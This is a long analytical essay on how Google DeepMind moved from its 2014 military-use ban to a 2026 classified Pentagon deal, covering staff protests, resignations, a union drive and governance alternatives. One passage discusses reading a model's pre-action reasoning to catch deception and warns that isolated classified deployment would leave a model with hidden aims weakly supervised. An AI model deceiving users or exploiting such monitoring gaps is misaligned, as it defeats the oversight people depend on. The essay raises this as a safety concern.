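The ban on military and intelligence uses was the easiest condition of the 2014 sale to check, because it is usually obvious whether a customer is a military organization. In April 2026, Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

In 2018 Google adopted a narrower ban that covered the whole company. It deleted that ban in February 2025 and signed the agreement less than fifteen months later.

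### Project Maven and the 2018 rules

Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the project in 2018, and several resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that management gave way, decided not to renew the contract, and became wary of defence work in general.

Pichai published the AI Principles that June. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to build weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms". Later that year it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

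The new rules covered Google Brain and the cloud business as well as DeepMind, so in one sense DeepMind's founders had won an argument with Google. But the rules were much narrower than the 2014 term as Hassabis described it. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The AI Principles were also only a policy that Google had adopted and could rewrite by itself, whereas the 2014 term was part of an agreement with DeepMind's sellers. Neither side has published an amendment or waiver of that term, so it is unclear whether Google formally ended it, reinterpreted it, or stopped observing it.

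In July 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. DeepMind's three founders and Jeff Dean signed as individuals. Google could not repeal these personal pledges, though they were also unenforceable.

### The 2024 letter

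In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, were available to Israel's defence ministry.

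In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking management to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using the lab's technology through Google Cloud, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Time magazine reported the letter that August.

Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, told staff that June that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of use. This did not really answer the letter, because the signatories were worried about what Google Cloud's customers did with the lab's models, not accusing their colleagues of building weapons. The lab had no authority over those customers. Employees told Time that management had given them no meaningful response.

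The merger had greatly widened this gap. When DeepMind mostly did research, it could keep its technology away from armies by turning down a few projects. Once its models were part of Google's general catalogue, an army could buy them without the lab doing anything.

### The rewrite of February 2025

Hassabis and James Manyika, who had taken over Google Research, announced revised AI Principles on 4 February 2025. The revision removed the list of applications Google would not pursue. Google now promised to go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, with appropriate human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

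Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. First, AI had changed since 2018 from a specialised research subject into a general technology that billions of people used, and Google's rules had to change with it. Second, countries were competing for leadership in AI. The two men thought that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

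The second reason explains why Google wanted more defence work, but not why it removed the surveillance clause, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms. A defender of the rewrite could argue that the reference to international law still covers such surveillance, so Google gave up little.

An engineer who objected to a contract under the 2018 rules could point to a sentence that forbade it. Now that the 2025 rules have replaced them, the engineer has to show that executives misjudged the benefits and risks, usually without seeing the contract.

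### What Google agreed to in April 2026

The Pentagon had already signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies. Google's agreement covered unclassified work, including the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. In January 2026, a Pentagon memo gave AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

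Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to Pentagon contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

Google's intentions were fairly public by then. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Gemini agents would first go to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret" (Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026)).

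Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract and would give the Pentagon access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

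Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the text of their classified AI deal. Most of what outsiders know comes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the terms. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays the phrase "any lawful government purpose" and says that classified networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Google reportedly has no veto over particular uses (Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026)). According to Tom's Hardware, it must also help modify its AI's safeguards for the government.

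The agreement mentions weapons and surveillance, but sources differ on whether it prohibits these uses. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, translates the clause as saying that, without appropriate human oversight and control, the military must not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Alex Turner's July 2026 essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, gives the wording as "should not", which he considers non-binding. In contracts, "must" and "shall" normally create duties, while "should" usually expresses a wish. Google's public statements also use "should not", so Turner's version is probably closer to the text.

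Even if the clause were a firm prohibition, it would cover only domestic surveillance, so it would not protect people outside the United States. It would also allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, and if Google has no veto, the Pentagon decides which oversight is appropriate.

Google might also never learn of a breach. Some managers reassured staff that the military was getting "only API access", which suggests that requests pass through Google's computers, where Google can check them. Turner doubts this and guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to the company. He bases this on the isolation that classified systems require, not on the contract, but an officer seems unlikely to send secret plans to a commercial data centre.

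If he is right, the arrangement also weakens a safety measure unrelated to weapons policy. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, a method the lab discusses in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's staff could not read that reasoning on a classified network. The military could train its own people to do it, but Turner expects that by default nobody will. A model with hidden aims would then have the weakest supervision in a place where it could do enormous damage.

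Some evidence suggests that Google still refuses military work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. So the review has stopped a project at least once. But the reviewers knew what that project was for, whereas an agreement that permits every lawful purpose gives them no later proposals to review.

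### The staff letters and the 25-page proposal

Google employees tried to limit or stop the agreement before they knew its terms. In late February, about 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition asking Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to fight for limits. In April, a second letter urged Pichai to refuse all classified military work. It had more than 560 signatures when employees published it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and later more than 600. News that Google had signed the agreement came out within hours.

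Employees had forced Google to back out of Project Maven in 2018, but their position was weaker in 2026. Google had no written ban for them to cite, several competitors had accepted similar terms, and the government had just punished a company for refusing. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven.

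Turner, who organised the petition to Dean, had worked at the lab as a safety researcher. He thought a mass protest would fail, but one irreplaceable person might succeed by threatening to leave. Dean was the obvious candidate because he had signed the 2018 pledge and spoken publicly against mass surveillance. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, although Google was officially silent. Turner also asked Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf. Microsoft filed one, but Google didn't.

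Turner expected Pichai to defuse any objection with vague promises, so he took holiday to draft 25 pages of specific contract language and oversight rules for Dean to demand. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the draft. It ruled out profiling people who were not under specific suspicion and targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review government contracts, with two seats for the cloud division. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. It would advise Pichai and the chief scientist in private, and they could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose each time they did. Management could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found.

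The proposal was modest compared with DeepMind's earlier plans. It gave nobody outside Google a vote and contained no veto. It relied mainly on the threat of embarrassment in front of colleagues, which can work in a company that depends on scarce researchers.

The plan's weak point was its reliance on the chief scientist, whom Pichai appoints. Turner chose to rely on one person because he trusted Dean, who held the job. Dean left Google in August, less than five months after Turner showed him the plan. Pichai would have chosen his successor, who would have appointed the next reviewers.

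The proposal's progress through management, as Turner describes it, went like this:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Turner has lunch with Dean in California and suggests that Dean lead the review body. Dean does not take up the idea |
| 1 April | Turner messages Hassabis directly. Hassabis tells him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal |
| Early April | The two do not reply. After a reminder, one of them refers Turner to more junior colleagues |
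| Mid-April | The junior colleagues like the proposal but say an answer will take months |
| Later in April | Turner asks the senior staff to decide either way and offers to fly to London. They do not reply |
| 27 April | Google signs. Turner learns of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal |

This account comes from Turner alone, and he has not disclosed what Dean said at lunch. Turner acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a reason for their silence that they could not share. Large companies also rarely adopt a contract that a research scientist drafted on holiday. But the dates are specific, and Google has not publicly disputed them.

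Hassabis asked for an evaluation, but his own policy staff apparently never gave him one before Google signed. That matters more than a rejection would have. Either he did not follow up or he knew that the decision lay elsewhere. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses. If they were sincere, they had little idea what their own company was about to do.

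Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He wanted Google to make a principled offer and be ready to walk away.

### "Nothing's changed"

According to Turner, Hassabis later told the lab's staff that Google's principles had not changed. He said Google needed to work with governments, and that it judged each project by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harms. On his last day at the lab, Turner pointed out to colleagues that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans.

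Hassabis's statement is false as a description of the written rules. He may have meant that the company's values were the same and that its reviewers still turned down bad projects, and the withdrawal from the drone competition supports that reading.

| Date | Rule | What it ruled out | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Term of the sale, as Hassabis described it | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Presumably Google and the sellers together |
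| June 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons mainly meant to injure people; surveillance that violates international norms | Google |
| July 2018 | Pledge signed by DeepMind, its founders and Dean | Support for lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory |
| February 2025 | Revised AI Principles | No named use | Google |
| April 2026 | Pentagon agreement, as reported | No lawful use, though some "should not" happen without human oversight | Google and the Pentagon |

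Google has defended the agreement in similar terms each time. It told reporters that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider added that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after the company signed it. Four months later, Walker's department took over DeepMind's responsibility team.

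### The argument over arming democracies

Supporters of the change can argue that democratic institutions should decide how AI is used in war and surveillance. Voters choose the government, legislators write the laws on both, and courts enforce them. If Google's executives, or a board of eminent people in London, could forbid a lawful military operation, a few unelected people would have a power over national defence that nobody had given them. An army also cannot safely plan around software that its supplier may withdraw during a crisis.

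The competition that Hassabis and Manyika described is another argument for military work. China's armed forces will use the best AI they can get. If the strongest American companies refuse to help their own government, military power shifts towards a state with less respect for the rights those companies want to protect. Restraint in peacetime can also leave a country without what it needs in a war. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links to drones, which makes drones that can finish an attack on their own far more useful.

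Refusing might also have achieved very little. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. Without Gemini, the Pentagon would have had slightly less choice. Google would have lost whatever influence it had over how the military used AI, and perhaps faced the treatment Anthropic got.

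A lot of classified work is harmless or protective, such as translation, maintenance scheduling and defence against hackers. A ban as wide as the one in 2014 would have kept all of that from democracies' armies too.

These are strong reasons for Google to work with armed forces, but the 2018 rules already allowed that. To justify the rewrite, its defenders need reasons for dropping the limits on weapons and surveillance. The Ukrainian example is a decent reason to drop the limit on weapons. Nothing in the argument about China requires surveillance that violates international norms.

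Defenders of the agreement also need to explain why Google should give up any say in how its technology is used. Turner assumes, for the sake of argument, that democracies will lose without autonomous weapons. Even then, Google could have listed the uses it would support and declined the rest, so he thinks it didn't have to choose between helping democracies and keeping limits.

"Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because legislators wrote most surveillance law when agencies needed people to read what they collected, and the cost of paying them limited how many citizens a government could watch. An agency that uses a model to read everything no longer has that limit, and it breaks no law. Google could lobby Congress to pass new rules, but the agreement took effect without them.

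Each company can truthfully say that rivals will supply the technology if it refuses, but that argument would justify abandoning any limit at all. It was also less certain than it seemed in April that rivals would do so, because Google is one of very few companies with a frontier model. If Google had stood with Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or do without two of its best suppliers. Anthropic remains one of the leading AI companies after its refusal, and a judge called the government's designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Google is far larger and could probably have survived the same treatment, though it had more government contracts to lose and faced antitrust cases brought by the same government.

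### The resignations of October 2026

Turner left after the agreement, and so did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had "lost its moral compass". More people left the lab in October.

Sofia Liguori, whose resignation Biddle reported, had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She did not work on military projects, but learned about Nimbus while on maternity leave and returned in August 2025 determined to discuss it. Breese reports that a senior manager refused to put Nimbus on a team meeting's agenda. Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. She stopped working when the Pentagon agreement became public, using up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

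Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had resigned earlier that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC report at length, including an anonymous employee who thought that many motivated people might leave and that people early in their careers could replace them. If that happens, opposition inside the lab will shrink with each resignation. A Google spokesperson replied that the company followed a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts and protected employees who raised concerns.

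Liguori, an engineer, spoke out despite a clause in her contract that barred her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life. About two weeks later, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Her public criticism achieved more in that time than 600 signatures had in April, but her request was also much easier for Google to grant, since it lost no customers by dropping the clause.

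### The union

Some staff in London concluded that letters were useless without legal standing. They began campaigning for a union in February 2025, when Google rewrote its AI Principles. On 5 May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore the ban on weapons and surveillance tools, set up independent ethics oversight, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*.

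The organisers cited a vote of 98% in favour, but only members of the Communication Workers Union had voted, and Fortune (2026) noted that there was no vote among the lab's wider staff. On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

The talks went badly. John Chadfield, an officer of the Communication Workers Union, said management had sent human resources staff who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in Wired, explains that the unions want the committee to confirm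 they have enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company.

By that account, the bid covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a figure of 1,200 employees in London. Neither source gives the number who have joined a union. Google DeepMind's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company respected employees' right to choose, had listened to the union's supporters and opponents, and had acted in good faith. The committee had not announced a ruling by early December, and the ballot was still to come.

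Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over work with the Pentagon. Steinhorn reports that management argues staff could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Management is largely right about the law. When the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays but can refuse to discuss anything else.

Recognition would still give employees representatives whom managers have to meet, which they had not gained through any of the staff letters since 2018. British law on strikes covers disputes over the allocation of work, so a demand for the right to refuse certain projects has a better legal footing than a demand to cancel a contract with an army. A strike by people who maintain Gemini could hurt Google quickly.

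### What Google decided and what the lab's leaders supported

Google made the main commercial decisions. It signed the Maven and Nimbus contracts and amended its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Nobody has named the person who signed the amendment. Google's cloud division, under Thomas Kurian, sells to governments, and Pichai is responsible for both that division and the lab. No report mentions a step that required Google DeepMind's consent, and if the lab's leaders had a say, it was through informal influence.

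The rewrite of the principles is different because Hassabis signed it. Google could have changed its policy without him, but his signature made it much harder for employees to argue that Google had forced the change on DeepMind. He had already told Time that he did not see giving up the 2014 ban as a compromise, and in 2026 he defended the new rules to his staff.

It is less certain what Hassabis would have chosen freely. By 2025 he could not have stopped the rewrite by objecting, and executives in that position often publicly support what they cannot prevent. But his arguments about democracies are coherent and widely shared, and he may have changed his position on military work simply because the world had changed.

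Dean went furthest in public, with the brief supporting Anthropic, but did not link his departure to the Pentagon. Shane Legg, who also signed the 2018 pledge, has not explained how the pledge fits with the agreement. Turner knew of only one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal, and does not name them.

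## Would an independent DeepMind have been safer?

Hassabis spent about six years seeking a legal structure that would keep AGI out of Google's sole control, but he now doubts that such structures work. Two researchers who left the lab this year think his original view was right. They disagree with him about whether a trusted insider can protect the public as well as an outside body could. Neither side can dispute the practical difficulty that an independent lab would have needed someone else's money.

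### A seat at the table

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", so that nobody would have to rely on anyone's good character. Later he put his energy into "trust that was actually useful". If Google's leaders trusted him, he would be in the room when a safety question came up and could help settle it. Turner quotes and attacks these remarks in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

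Hassabis also thinks that formal structures fail under pressure, and that rules written years in advance set limits in the wrong places. Suleyman, once the founder most in favor of outside oversight, has reached a similar conclusion.

DeepMind's history supports the complaint about rules, since the reported 2014 clause on AGI did not cover dangerous models short of AGI. But after 2015 the founders mostly asked for a group of people to make decisions rather than a list of rules. If good rules are hard to write in advance, it matters even more who decides later, because a board that sees unreleased models can respond in 2026 to a danger that nobody had thought of in 2016.

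The complaint about pressure also applies to personal trust. Page, Hassabis's most important ally at Google, left in December 2019, and Google ended the talks sixteen months later.

Both founders also have some reason to play down what they failed to get, since Hassabis stayed at Google and Suleyman went on to work for Google and then Microsoft. Still, few people have spent as long trying to design such a structure, so their loss of faith in it is some evidence against it.

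### "Trust is not Governance"

Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned in the autumn, argues the opposite in his 2026 essay *Trust is not Governance*. He contends that personal trust cannot replace independent oversight. One can accept this and still think highly of Hassabis, because oversight is mainly useful when a trusted person turns out to be wrong, loses an argument or leaves.

Turner asks what Hassabis's seat at the table has achieved. By his account, Hassabis had that seat for every contract Turner objected to, yet the employees who raised ethical concerns about the Pentagon agreement won no binding concession. Google's terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined.

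This is decent evidence, but it covers only one kind of decision, and Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have averted something worse. An insider's successes also tend to stay secret. If Hassabis had talked Pichai out of a dangerous release in 2024, neither man would have had much reason to announce it.

But that secrecy is a weakness of the arrangement. Outsiders can't tell an insider who has quietly prevented bad decisions from one who has prevented none. The trustees DeepMind proposed in 2017 would have published their decisions, so people could have judged whether the trustees were doing any good.

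Trust between Hassabis and Google's chief executive also helps only if both are still in their jobs when it is needed. If each had a 10% chance of leaving in any year (an invented figure), the chance that both were still there after ten years would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Board members leave too, but their replacements get the same votes, while a new chief executive wouldn't inherit the previous one's friendship with Hassabis.

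Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab in August 2026. Nolan reported that he told staff at the time that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. So he gave up the power to decide at about the time when, by his own forecast, it would matter most. He had described to Mallaby a seat from which he could help decide a safety issue, but he can now only advise.

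Employees are another informal check on Google, but that check has weakened. A person Fortune interviewed said that after the 2018 protests over Project Maven, Google shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. By early May 2026 about a thousand people had reportedly signed the open letter against military work, but the Pentagon agreement remained in place.

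Kirsch sees the London union campaign as a route to independent oversight. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described it as a bid for the first union at any frontier AI lab. That route would be slow, because even a recognised union could not force Google to bargain over ethics. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. He no longer believes society can rely on ethical people to stand firm, after watching several stay silent.

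### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

Two of Google's main competitors have the kind of formal safeguard that DeepMind's founders wanted, and both have had a serious test.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its business was still controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

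The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman is the best example of Hassabis's claim that structures fail under pressure. The directors had a clear legal right to remove him and used it, but he was reinstated within days. Google could have put the same pressure on an independent DeepMind as Microsoft put on OpenAI, by offering jobs and chips to everyone who disliked a decision of the trustees. The six eminent people on DeepMind's list could not have run a lab without its researchers.

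But OpenAI's directors made mistakes that other directors could avoid. They explained almost nothing to the staff, many of whom expected to sell shares soon and stood to lose a lot of money. They never said that a particular model was too dangerous to release, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a board objects to one. Blocking a release is also a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and fewer people would resign over it.

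When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. A safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI accepted several of these terms in negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the change because they supervise charities. No official had comparable authority over Google when it ended the talks with DeepMind in 2021. If DeepMind had become a charity, it would have had a public regulator, but the founders' preferred legal form, a company limited by guarantee, doesn't automatically come with one.

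Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

Anthropic, which has no corporate parent, refused the Pentagon's terms earlier this year. It has remained one of the leading labs despite the government's retaliation, so an independent lab can refuse a very powerful customer and survive.

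The trust's contribution is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, led the refusal, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to overrule anyone. They may have helped just by existing, since directors elected by people who hold no shares are less likely to punish a chief executive for losing revenue. Or they may have made no difference, because founders who care enough about safety to create such a trust are also more likely to refuse such a contract, even without trustees.

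Anthropic's independence also had limits. Amazon and Google, both government contractors, supply most of its computing power and kept doing so during the dispute. If they had stopped, the trustees could have done nothing.

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because several labs faced it within a few months.

| Company | Outside control over the board in early 2026 | Response to the Pentagon |
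|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees can elect a majority of directors | Refused |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Agreed, saying it had kept the same limits as Anthropic |
| Google | None; Page and Brin hold most of the votes | Agreed |
| xAI | None; Elon Musk controls it | Agreed |

Four companies are too few to show whether formal safeguards make a difference. The only company to refuse had one, which appears to support Kirsch and Turner. But two of the four had safeguards, so if safeguards had no effect and exactly one company was going to refuse for its own reasons, there would still be a 50% chance that it was one of those two. OpenAI's agreement also shows that outside control of the board doesn't guarantee a refusal.

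An independent DeepMind might not have behaved like Anthropic, either. Hassabis would presumably have led it, and he publicly defended Google's decision to drop the limits on weapons and surveillance, though he might have argued differently if he hadn't worked for Google. The trustees might have objected, but the founders' list of candidates included a former head of the CIA, who may well have favoured helping the Pentagon.

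Military use is nevertheless the area where independence would most plausibly have changed the outcome. If DeepMind had owned its models and licensed them to Google only for search, Google couldn't have sold them to the Pentagon without asking DeepMind.

### Who would have paid?

Under the 2018 term sheet, DeepMind would have received $1.5 billion a year for ten years. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion, about 61 times that annual amount.

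Comparing the two sums directly exaggerates the problem, because Alphabet's spending also pays for YouTube, search and the cloud business. DeepMind's British company had administrative costs of about £1.1 billion (roughly $1.4 billion) in 2024, which the grant would barely have covered. But the company owned almost no equipment, so an independent DeepMind would also have had to pay for its own data centres or rent computing power at market prices.

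The grant was also fixed while costs were growing. A lab that spent $100 million on computing power in its first year and had to double that every year to keep up would need $1.6 billion in its fifth year, more than the annual grant of $1.5 billion. The annual grant equaled 6% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2018, which was about $25 billion, but only 1.6% in 2025. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Microsoft and three other technology giants planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $1.5 billion every twenty hours.

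An independent DeepMind almost certainly couldn't have stayed at the frontier on the grant, and would have needed another large backer. As a company limited by guarantee, it would have had no shares to sell, which would have made a backer harder to find. OpenAI couldn't raise enough as a pure nonprofit, so in 2019 it created a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested about $13 billion over the following years. DeepMind's trustees would probably have faced the same choice within a few years of independence, and any investor of that size would have wanted some influence.

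An independent DeepMind might have raised money more easily than seemed likely in 2018. After ChatGPT, investors competed to fund AI labs, and AlphaFold would have made DeepMind one of the most attractive. It could also have taken money and chips from two or three rival companies, as Anthropic has, so that no single one could shut it down. This would have given DeepMind less independence than its founders imagined, but more than it had under Google.

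DeepMind could also have left the AI race to work on science. AlphaFold needed far less computing power than a large language model, and $1.5 billion a year would have paid for a superb research institute. That lab would have been safe in that it built nothing very dangerous. But Google would still have had Google Brain, which had invented the transformer, and would surely have built something like Gemini without Hassabis, Legg or their safety team. The danger to the public depends on the strongest models that anyone builds, not on how careful one lab is. This is the best argument for Hassabis staying inside Google, stronger than his complaints about boards.

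### What a rich owner can do for safety

Google's ownership of DeepMind may even have made some things safer. Google earns its money from advertising, so it doesn't need to release a model to pay salaries, and the lab's leaders don't have to keep impressing investors. Pichai can also delay a model without asking outside shareholders, if Page and Brin don't object. Since 2023, Google has had one frontier project instead of two, whereas an independent DeepMind would have been another competitor.

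Google's handling of its chatbot LaMDA is some evidence that a large company may be more cautious than a start-up. LaMDA was already capable in 2021, but Google kept it from the general public for well over a year, partly because a rich company with a good reputation had a lot to lose from an embarrassing product. A start-up that needed customers might have released it sooner.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google rushed out Bard within months. Google now had to defend the advertising revenue that had let it wait. According to Huxiu, Hassabis has admitted that he didn't plan for AI to develop through today's fierce commercial competition and had hoped to weigh each step more carefully.

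A well-funded owner can therefore afford to slow down, but it has little reason to when its rivals keep going. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that acceleration. An independent DeepMind would have been under the same pressure, with less money.

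Private companies have some control over when they face pressure from public shareholders. In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Alphabet was a public company long before it owned DeepMind. Its shares fell by 4 or 5% on the day it announced the August shake-up, including Dean's departure, so its executives learn quickly when investors are unhappy.

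### The slowdown that Hassabis supported

In July 2026 Hassabis returned to the idea of a formal structure, this time outside Google. He proposed a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the testing had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before companies could deploy them in the United States.

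He wanted independent members to hold a majority on the body's board. The 3-3-3 plan he had sought from Google in 2016 would have given outsiders only a third of the seats.

Hassabis's proposal is a little awkward given his view that governance structures fail under pressure, but the two can be reconciled. A board at one lab restrains only that lab, which then falls behind, while a common standard would bind its American competitors as well. The testers could also update their tests as models change, which addresses the complaint about rules written years ahead. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the proposal, calls the broken condition of the 2014 sale "a cautionary tale".

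The proposal is probably the best evidence that Hassabis's position has been useful. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment by mid-September, and that his essay had started the talks. A critic outside the industry would have struggled to bring the three companies together.

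On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading labs need to pace the development of their models. Musk agreed within an hour, and Altman soon after. Hassabis wrote that evening that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". Berkowitz counted this as the fourth big lab endorsing a slower pace, but Hassabis no longer ran the lab and made no promise on Google's behalf in his message.

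David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already conceded that Chinese projects would overtake American labs if those labs slowed down by more than their lead over China.

Google made its own commitment on 29 September, when Pichai and other technology executives signed an accord at the White House. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that they promised internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. Pichai compared the new processes to large corporations' existing financial controls. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulator. President Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", and said he was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, though IANS reported no settled membership or powers for it.

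None of the reported terms requires a company to train or release models more slowly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day and released three more models over the following seven weeks.

Google may have tested all four thoroughly despite releasing them so quickly, but the pace is hard to call a slowdown. Trustees at an independent DeepMind could have held back the lab's own models that autumn, if they had agreed with Hassabis and been willing to let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move ahead. At Google, the decision is Pichai's, and he has the money to wait but has not publicly committed to doing so.
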